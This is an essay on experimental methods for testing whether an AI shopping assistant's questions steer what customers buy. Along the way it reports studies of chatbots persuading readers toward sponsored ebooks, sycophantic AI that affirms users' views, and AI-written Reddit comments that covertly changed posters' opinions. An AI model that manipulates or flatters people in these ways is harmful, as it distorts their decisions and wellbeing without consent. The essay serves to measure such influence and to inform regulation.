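People also justify their choices, and in choice blindness experiments they even defend choices they never made. A trial on end-of-life care suggests that they may stand by a choice after learning how someone influenced it. According to GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, patients in the trial filled in one of three forms about the care they would want. Nearly 80% ended up with comfort care when it was preselected on the form, 61% when they had to choose for themselves, and 43% when life-extending treatment was preselected.

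The researchers then explained the three forms and let patients change their answers. GeriPal reports that 2.1% did, while Medical Xpress (2013) reports that none changed their preferred care plan. The 37-point gap between the two forms with preselected answers means that the form determined the choice of at least 37% of patients, yet almost nobody reversed their choice. Halpern, one of the researchers, took this as a sign that many patients have no deep-seated preferences about such care. If so, they had no earlier preference to return to. They were content with a choice that another form would have changed.

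Premise 3 can fail because people with regrets may be less likely to answer the survey. Suppose 200 of 1,000 buyers in one arm regret their purchase and 100 of 1,000 do in the other. If half of the people with regrets answer, and 90% of everyone else does, the survey finds regret among 12.2% of those who answered in the first arm and 5.8% in the second. The measured gap is about 6 points instead of the true 10, although the response rates look similar (82% and 86%). Even equal response rates wouldn't rule out bias, since different kinds of people may have dropped out of each arm. Return records help because they cover all buyers.

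A follow-up can also miss an increase in regret because most people in an arm weren't steered. Suppose a question steers 20% of users and raises their rate of regret from 10% to 20%. Regret in the whole arm rises only from 10% to 12%, and an experiment would need about 3,800 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

So the company's evidence may show that its questions cause little regret, if the confidence interval is narrow and few customers are missing from the data, but it can't show that the questions have no influence. The evidence would be more informative about harm if the company showed customers in both arms the same full list of laptops before asking whether they would choose differently.

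### Regret with other causes

More regret in one arm doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Random assignment balances luck on average when both arms buy equally risky products, but a question may lead more people to take a sensible risk. Suppose a refurbished laptop costs $300 less than a new one and breaks 10% of the time, compared with 2% for the new one, and a breakdown costs $500. The refurbished laptop is then $260 cheaper on average, counting breakdowns. If one question leads 60% of users to buy it and another leads 40% to, and everyone whose laptop breaks regrets the purchase, the first question will produce more regret (6.8% compared with 5.2%) even though it saves users more money on average.

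Regret can depend on how someone made a decision as well as on the result. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) showed this in *Would I regret being different?* They asked people to imagine being a new analyst whose report disappoints a client. The analyst had used an AI tool in some versions and had help from a senior colleague in others. Participants then filled in the Decision Regret Scale as if they were the analyst.

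The client was equally unhappy in every version, but regret was higher on average when the analyst had used AI. It was also higher when the analyst had gone against what others at the firm usually did. The decisions were imagined, so real regret may differ. Still, comparing an AI assistant with a human adviser could show more regret with the AI even if both led to equally good purchases. Comparing two versions of the same assistant avoids this problem.

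Asking about regret may also cause it. *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which questions about regret over breast cancer surgery caused a patient to feel it. If the experimenter asks both arms the same questions, this effect may cancel out. The experimenter could also leave a random part of each arm out of the survey and compare return rates between people who were surveyed and people who weren't, which would show whether the survey itself makes people send things back.

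Telling people about an attempt to influence them can have a larger effect. In the book experiment, 26 of the 404 people in the persuading arm switched from the book to the dollar after the disclosure, and 5 switched the other way. In the search arm, 10 switched to the dollar and 5 to the book. The keep rate therefore fell by about 4 points more in the persuading arm (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 7).

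Some of these people may have concluded that the chatbot had oversold their book, while others may have liked the book just as much but resented the manipulation. The drop was almost the same in the arm that had seen labels and a warning from the start, which suggests that the news about sponsorship wasn't the only cause. The disclosure also presented the study as research on manipulation by AI, which may have been enough to annoy people. But many participants in the labeled arm hadn't identified the promoted books, so they may still have learned something new from the disclosure.

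Even after the drop, 32.4% of the persuading arm kept their book, compared with 31.8% of the search arm. The drop alone suggests regret, but the final rates are almost the same. Experimenters should therefore measure regret before they disclose anything, as Salvi and colleagues did, and report what happens afterward as a separate result. They could also offer to swap the book for another, since a reader who is angry but still likes the book would have little reason to accept.

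### Comparing regret between arms

The most defensible estimate is the difference in average regret between randomly assigned arms. Suppose 500 people per arm fill in the Decision Regret Scale two weeks after talking to an assistant. Those asked "How much would you pay?" score 22 on average, and those asked "What will you use it for?" score 18. If the standard deviation is 20 in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference is about 1.5 to 6.5, so the first question caused more regret on average.

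As with purchases, the averages should include everyone assigned to each arm. People who bought nothing can rate their decision not to buy.

Akbulut and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their five-day trial of personalized chatbots. People whose chatbot had a summary of their survey answers reported 0.13 standard deviations more regret than those whose chatbot didn't. The interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.29, so the result is consistent with no effect or a modest increase. The measure also combined regret about decisions with regret about sharing information, and someone may regret telling a chatbot about a divorce without regretting anything they did on its advice.

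How long to wait before measuring regret depends on how long people need to judge what they chose. A diner knows by the next morning whether the restaurant was any good, but a laptop buyer may need several weeks, and someone who changed careers may need a year. During a longer wait, more participants drop out, and other events have more time to affect how the rest feel. The return period may also end, after which people who regret a purchase can no longer show it by sending the product back.

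Regret may also change over time. According to *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer*, Brehaut and colleagues describe their scale as an indicator of regret at a given point in time, and their original study did not measure its stability. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) later found a test-retest correlation of 0.71 for a Chinese version, which is acceptable but allows for some change in people's scores.

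An experimenter who doesn't know which delay is best can randomize it. A third of each arm could answer after three days, a third after three weeks and a third after three months. Each person answers only once, so an early survey can't affect a later one. If the choice was a laptop with a 30-day return period, the three-week group would still have time to send it back.

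## Testing an assistant in live use

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test that randomized a deployed assistant's questions and reported what people then chose. The closest is an experiment at Gorgias, whose AI agent handles about 200,000 shopper messages a day for online shops. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (Jarboui and Memari, 2025) compared two rules for when the agent should ask a question and when it should recommend a product. Under the old rule, a language model judged whether the shopper's request was vague. Under the new one, the agent searched the catalog and asked a question if many products matched about equally well.

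Conversations were longer under the new rule. The share that led to a purchase rose slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and Jarboui and Memari don't report which products people bought. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), an older analysis of web search, measured how often people clicked on clarifying questions, which doesn't show whether the questions changed a choice either.

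Suppose a supermarket's assistant plans a week of dinners and orders the ingredients, and users can choose a standard plan or a more expensive premium one. The assistant currently opens with "What's your budget this week?", and the supermarket is considering "Is there anything to celebrate this week?" instead. To test whether the opening question affects which plan users order, the supermarket sets up three arms, one for each question and one in which the assistant offers both plans straight away. The main outcome is whether a user orders a premium plan at least once in four weeks, and users who order nothing are counted as not ordering one.

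### Users, conversations or messages

The supermarket could randomize each user once, each conversation, or each message in which the assistant might ask something. There are more conversations than users to randomize, but the assistant's memory can carry the effects of one condition into a later conversation assigned to the other.

Suppose that asking about budget instead of celebrations lowers premium orders by 10 percentage points, and that the assistant remembers a user's budget and keeps to it in later weeks, whichever question it asks. If users are randomly assigned a question again in each conversation, the two groups differ by 10 points in the first. By the second, half of the users in each group have already given a budget, so the new question doesn't affect them and the gap falls to 5 points, then to 2.5 in the third. An analyst who pooled all the conversations would conclude that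 the choice of question hardly matters.

Clearing the assistant's memory doesn't fully solve this, because people still remember their earlier conversations. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal problems with an AI for three weeks and reset the chat history after every conversation. People who talked to a neutral AI, or to one that affirmed their views, still felt slightly more understood by it as the weeks went on.

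The supermarket should therefore assign each user to one arm and keep them there. Tannenbaum (2026) did this in *Selling in the Wild*. He randomized 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites, assigning most of them to no sales agent, an agent called Javo, or an agent built on GPT-5.2. Returning visitors always got the same arm. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and he doesn't claim to have registered the study or obtained outside ethics approval, so his results need independent confirmation. He didn't randomize the agents' questions, but many of his precautions would suit a test that did.

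One precaution is to link a person's devices when they log in, so that the same user doesn't get one arm on a phone and another on a laptop. The supermarket could go further and assign whole households, since two people may plan the same dinners. Users in different arms also share the same stock. A hotel room booked by someone in one arm is unavailable to everyone else, so Tannenbaum planned to repeat the analysis without sold-out dates. Similarly, if the celebration question makes the supermarket run out of salmon, users in the other arms can't order it.

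An A/A test, in which both groups get the same assistant, is also a useful first step. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, that suggests a fault in the assignment or the records. Of Tannenbaum's 100 sites, 98 passed. Once the real test starts, the supermarket should count the users in each arm. If it assigns users to two arms by flipping a fair coin and gets 10,400 and 9,600, something has almost certainly gone wrong.

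### Repeated conversations by the same users

Ten conversations with one user contain less information than one conversation with each of ten users, because a person who ordered the premium plan last week will probably do so again. If every user has m conversations, the effective number is:

effective number = number of conversations / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one user's conversations. It is 0 if the outcomes of a user's conversations are no more alike than those of different users, and 1 if each user's conversations all have the same outcome.

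Suppose each arm has 1,000 users who plan dinners with the assistant once a week for ten weeks, for a total of 10,000 conversations per arm, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size per arm is 10,000 / 5.5, or about 1,800 conversations. If around half of the conversations lead to a premium order, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two arms is the estimate plus or minus about 3.3 points. An analyst who treated all 10,000 conversations as independent would report plus or minus 1.4 points, and would wrongly call a 3-point difference statistically significant.

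The loss depends heavily on ρ. In a 14-day test of a search system, described in *Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search* (2026), one arm had 100,400 users and 249,100 sessions. This is roughly what those sessions would be worth:

| Correlation within users (ρ) | Effective number of sessions |
|---|---|
| 0.016 | 243,000 |
| 0.1 | 217,000 |
| 0.5 | 143,000 |
| 1 | 100,400 |

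These figures assume that everyone had the same number of sessions. If a few people account for many of them, the loss is greater.

The 0.016 estimate comes from *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025). Seven students rated an AI health coach's replies, and differences between the students explained only 1.6% of the variation. Seven people are too few to estimate this reliably, and what people spend on dinner probably depends much more on who they are. The supermarket avoids the problem in its main analysis by counting one outcome per user. If it also analyzes single conversations, it should use standard errors that allow for repeated visits, as the search test did.

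### Users who skip the question

Many users will ignore the question and ask for a plan. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, some people stopped answering because they were tired or found the questions irrelevant. Here are invented results for 1,000 users in each of two arms:

| | Users | Ordered premium |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about celebrations, answered | 600 | 56% |
| Asked about celebrations, skipped | 400 | 31% |
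| Asked about celebrations, all | 1,000 | 46% |
| Asked nothing | 1,000 | 40% |

The supermarket should first compare everyone by assigned group, whether or not they answered the question, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. This gives 46% against 40%, a difference of 6 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10). The 25-point gap between people who answered and people who skipped doesn't measure the effect of the question, because someone with a birthday coming up is more likely to answer and more likely to want the premium plan anyway.

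To estimate the effect on users who answer, the analyst divides by the share who do:

6 / 0.6 = 10 points

If this is right, the 600 people who answered would have ordered premium 46% of the time without the question, so the question did not cause 15 of the 25 points. The division assumes that the question has no effect on people who skip it, but they may still have read it and thought of a reason to celebrate. If reading it raised premium orders by 3 points among them, they would account for 1.2 of the 6 points, and the effect on people who answered would be 4.8 / 0.6, or 8 points.

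Dividing a percentage increase by the share of visitors who used the assistant is riskier. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, and 8.07% of visitors sent it a message. Tannenbaum divides the first number by the second to get 123.9%, but warns that this is an illustration and not the causal effect on those visitors. Suppose the average visitor spends $2 without an agent. A 10% increase is 20 cents per visitor, or about $2.48 per chat user if the agent didn't change what anyone else spent. That is a 124% increase if chat users would otherwise have spent $2 each, but 31% if they would have spent $8.

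The method also fails when the supermarket compares its two questions with each other, because different people may answer each one. The supermarket has a better option if the question appears only after the user has written something. Tannenbaum's two AI agents had the same greeting, and visitors sent their first message before either model had generated any text. The agent couldn't have influenced who started a conversation, so he could compare just the visitors who did (8.07% of one arm and 8.06% of the other). The supermarket could do the same, as long as it includes users who leave after seeing the question.

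The reports that shops usually see don't make these distinctions. Zoovu's *AI Guided Questions*, the documentation for a product that adds questions to online shops, describes a dashboard that shows the share of customers who ignored each question and how often customers clicked on products after each answer. Customers choose their own answers, so the figures for each answer partly reflect which customers gave it, though Zoovu presents them as showing how the answer "influences customer behavior".

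### Model updates and many variants

Tannenbaum fixed the versions of both models and their prompts before his trial began, so that no update could change the policies partway through. If the supermarket can't do that, it should update every arm at the same time and report results from before and after the update separately.

The supermarket should also keep the share of users assigned to each arm constant. Suppose the question has no effect, but an update makes the premium plans look better and raises the share of users who order premium from 40% to 60% in every arm. Before the update, the supermarket assigns 500 new users to each question. Afterward, it assigns 800 to the celebration question and 200 to the budget question. If we pool the two periods, 52% of the celebration arm order premium, compared with 46% of the budget arm, only because a larger share of the celebration arm joined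 after the update.

If the supermarket tries 20 openings that all have no effect, and tests each independently at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Holm's method, which Tannenbaum used for his three main hypotheses, corrects for this. The analyst sorts the results from the smallest p-value to the largest, requires the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold.

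The winning question's measured rate will also tend to be too high. If all 20 arms have the same true rate, and chance typically moves each measured rate by 1 point, the highest measured rate will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The supermarket should test the winning question again on new users before stating how large its effect is.

### Randomizing each time the assistant might ask

The supermarket could learn when a particular question has an effect by running a micro-randomized trial, in which software makes a new random choice each time it could intervene. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) proposed the design for health apps, where the software may make hundreds or thousands of these choices for one person. In Sense2Stop, a trial on quitting smoking, the software randomized every minute for ten days, according to *Estimating Causal Effects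 for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023).

For the supermarket, a coin flip each week could decide whether the assistant asks about celebrations. The outcome is whether the user orders premium that week. In these invented results, the effect depends on what happened the week before:

| | Asked this week | Not asked this week | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked last week | 46% | 38% | 8 points |
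| Asked last week | 40% | 38% | 2 points |

Averaged over both rows, asking raises premium orders by 5 points. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) calls such an average a causal excursion effect because it compares two brief departures from the trial's schedule of random choices. If only the previous week matters, adopting the question permanently would raise premium orders by just 2 points, from 38% for an assistant that never asked to 40% for one that asked every week.

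Micro-randomized trials suit choices that people make often and results that show up quickly. They are much less useful for studying someone who buys a laptop every five years. Statisticians are extending these trials. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) deals with long-term outcomes. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) works out how many people a trial needs when it has several options and a yes-or-no result, such as a test of how three wordings affect whether people place premium orders.

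### Estimating effects from existing logs

If the assistant already chooses some questions at random, the supermarket may be able to estimate their effects without a new experiment. The standard method is inverse probability weighting. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the formula:

V = (1/N) × Σ [ πₜ(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / πₗ(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ] × Rᵢ

V is the estimated average result under a target policy that the supermarket wants to evaluate. N is the number of conversations in the log. In conversation i, Xᵢ is what the assistant knew, Aᵢ is the question it asked, and Rᵢ is the result, here 1 for a premium order and 0 otherwise. πₗ is the probability that the assistant would ask that question under the policy it used when the log was recorded, and πₜ is the probability that it would ask it under the target policy.

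Suppose the assistant asks about celebrations 80% of the time when a user mentions guests and 20% of the time otherwise. In the remaining conversations it asks about budget. The log contains 2,000 conversations with different users:

| Premium orders | Guests mentioned | No guests mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about celebrations | 440 of 800 (55%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Asked about budget | 100 of 200 (50%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

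A simple count finds premium orders in 49% of all conversations with the celebration question and 26% of those with the budget question, a gap of 23 points. Most of the gap exists because the assistant tends to ask people with guests about celebrations. The formula corrects this by counting each conversation more heavily if its question was unlikely. For a policy that always asks about celebrations, πₜ is 1 for that question and 0 for the other, so the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 with guests and 1/0.2 = 5 without:

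always celebrations: (440 × 1.25 + 50 × 5) / 2,000 = 40%

always budget: (100 × 5 + 160 × 1.25) / 2,000 = 35%

The estimated effect is 5 points, which matches the difference within each column of the table. The large weights make the estimate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 12.

Now suppose the assistant always asks about celebrations when the user mentions guests and about budget when they don't. Two of the four cells in the table are then empty. Users with guests order premium 55% of the time and the others 20%, but nobody can tell how much of the 35-point gap comes from the question and how much from the guests. For the policy that always asks about celebrations, the formula gives 550 / 2,000, or 27.5%, instead of 40%, because users without guests contribute nothing. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this kind of bias, as Douglas and colleagues note.

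Real assistants fall between these cases. A language model's output often varies at random, but operators may not record how likely it was to ask each question. Ozolcer and Bae had to reconstruct such probabilities from their health coach's logs to evaluate when it should use tools such as web search. A reconstruction works only if it includes everything that influenced both the assistant's choice and the result. A safer method is for the operator to have separate software pick the question at random and save its probability. An assistant that randomizes its questions to earn more, as in Banchio and colleagues' model, would also provide usable data if it saved the probabilities.

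Evaluating a whole conversation is harder because the probabilities multiply. If the target policy asks five particular questions in a row, and the logged assistant had a 20% chance of asking each one, a matching conversation gets a weight of 3,125. Ozolcer and Bae avoided this problem by evaluating single turns, and they don't claim that their estimates hold for long conversations. In their study, using tools on every turn scored best on average but appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The study had only seven users, so this result is a reason to check subgroups but not strong evidence of harm.

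### Why laboratory results may not carry over

People in experiments often have less at stake than customers. Participants in *Is That Clear?* worked from assigned scenarios and did not have to use the smart lock they accepted. In the ebook experiments, readers could keep their book, but the chatbot in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* was instructed to continue until they had selected one, whereas a real shopper can leave without choosing.

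Real shoppers may also arrive with a clearer idea of what they want. Jarboui and Memari classified the first messages of a million conversations and found that almost 70% were about a product's details, use or availability. An assistant's questions have less opportunity to influence the choice of a shopper who only wants to know whether a lamp is in stock than that of someone told to imagine buying one.

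A live test can record actual spending and returns. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *An AI shopping assistant increased sales in a livestream experiment* that access to an assistant raised sales by 3% and lowered return rates by 12.55% in a randomized experiment. This shows the effect of having the assistant but doesn't isolate the effect of its questions. Tannenbaum's results don't isolate that effect either. Among visitors who started a conversation, those who talked to Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a qualified lead than those who talked to the agent built on GPT-5.2. Javo asked about people's needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for the other agent. But it also handled objections and proposed next steps differently, and Tannenbaum notes that he didn't randomize any of these behaviors separately.

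Customers also use an assistant repeatedly, whereas most laboratory studies test people only once. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is a good model for studying repeated exposure. They randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral AI, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those given an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, always with the same version of the model. People whose AI affirmed their views were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people given the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

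A researcher could study questions this way by keeping the four-arm structure but varying what the assistant asks. The survey schedule needs changing, because the arm without AI filled in surveys only at the beginning and end, while everyone else also answered questions after every session, which could itself have an effect. The researchers report that 15.7% of people in the AI arms didn't finish all the sessions and 10% of those in the arm without AI didn't finish both surveys, so the groups who remained may also differ. The supermarket can avoid both problems by relying on order records, which it has for everyone.

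### What simulated users can replace

Language models that play customers are cheap to run and can hold thousands of conversations overnight. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer service tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave most of their information at the start, and showed little real uncertainty. These are serious faults in a test of steering, because a person who isn't sure what they want is probably easier to steer.

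The choice of simulator can also affect results more than the question being tested does. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

The supermarket can still use simulated users to check that the assistant asks different questions in each arm, that it doesn't ask about budget in the wrong arm, and that the software records every assignment. It can also use them to find and discard questions that confuse the assistant, but not to find out how many customers will order the premium plan because of a question about birthdays.

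### Who can run the test, and who knows about it

Operators control nearly everything needed to test an assistant in live use. Shops that use Zoovu can give each question a priority from 1 to 5, reword it, reorder its answers and decide whether customers may skip it. Gorgias lets merchants choose among "educational", "balanced" and "pushy" settings, which determine how readily the agent stops asking questions and starts recommending products. An operator could quickly randomize any of these settings, but an outside researcher has no way to do so.

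Outsiders can get some data through volunteers. For *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), participants installed a browser extension that recorded how they used Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. *Straight to the Product* (2026) linked people's conversations with assistants to their later visits to shops. After 9.3% of answers that named a specific product, the person searched for that product, which is about 24 times the usual rate. The shop's records showed only an ordinary search visit. An operator that counts only clicks inside the chat would miss these people.

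Neither method randomizes the questions. Researchers could come closer by having a randomly chosen half of their volunteers tell the assistant "Don't ask me anything, just recommend." Some volunteers wouldn't comply and some assistants would ask anyway, so the analysis would again start by comparing all volunteers by the group they were assigned to.

Consent is harder to arrange in live use than in a laboratory. In Tannenbaum's trial, the website owners agreed in writing to the randomization, but visitors were covered only by each site's privacy notice and consent banner. Many visitors probably did not know they were in an experiment.

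Testing an assistant in live use can go badly, as a 2025 dispute shows. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. One kind used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had inferred from their earlier posts. The researchers argued that paid participants may not behave naturally when they know they are being watched.

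The AI comments persuaded the original writer 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the arm, compared with 3% for comments by ordinary users. But ordinary users weren't randomly assigned to posts, so only the comparison among the three AI arms was randomized. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on because those posts were later deleted. If some replies made people more likely to delete their posts, the posts remaining in the three AI arms are no longer comparable.

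The forum's users learned about the experiment only afterward. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that critics objected to the lack of informed consent, and that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand but couldn't enforce them, and that the researchers would not publish (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). SWI swissinfo.ch reported that the committee planned to review such studies more strictly and to consult online communities first.

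In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that people in a study have to know about its risks, even low ones. The supermarket could meet much of this concern by telling users, before it assigns them to an arm, that it is comparing ways of planning dinners and that they can decline. It doesn't need to reveal which questions it is testing until the end. Because everyone sees the same notice, it can't create a difference between arms by itself, though it may make people more wary and shrink the effect. The results will apply only to users who agree.

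### What the EU's ban on manipulation requires

Suppose a regulator suspects that the celebration question breaks the law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Its main provision on manipulation has several parts, and an average effect from a well-run experiment is relevant to only some of them:

| What someone has to show | What the average effect shows |
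|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques | Nothing about the technique |
| Its aim or effect is to distort behavior materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Behavior changed, but perhaps without impairing that ability |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Some people did, but not which ones |
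| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Nothing, unless the experiment measured harm |

The experiment helps most with the third part. In the earlier example, 46% of users ordered premium when the assistant asked about celebrations, and 40% did when it asked nothing. So at least 6 of every 46 premium buyers who were asked, or about 13%, would not have ordered it without the question. The true share could be much higher if the question also led some people not to order premium. A customer who complains can't use these numbers to prove that the question changed her own order.

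The size of the effect also depends on the comparison the regulator chooses. If the budget question lowers premium orders to 30%, using that question as the comparison raises the effect from 6 points to 16.

The other parts need different evidence. Internal messages or a history of settings could show why the supermarket chose the question. To test whether the question impairs informed decisions, researchers could randomly show some users a clear comparison of the two plans and their prices before they order. If the effect disappears, the question may have worked by keeping users from thinking about the price. If it doesn't, users may simply have decided that a birthday is worth the money.

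Harm is probably the hardest part to prove here. An extra €15 for dinner is unlikely to count as significant harm to most customers, even if the experiment proves that the question caused the spending. The same 6-point effect would be far more serious if the assistant sold loans.
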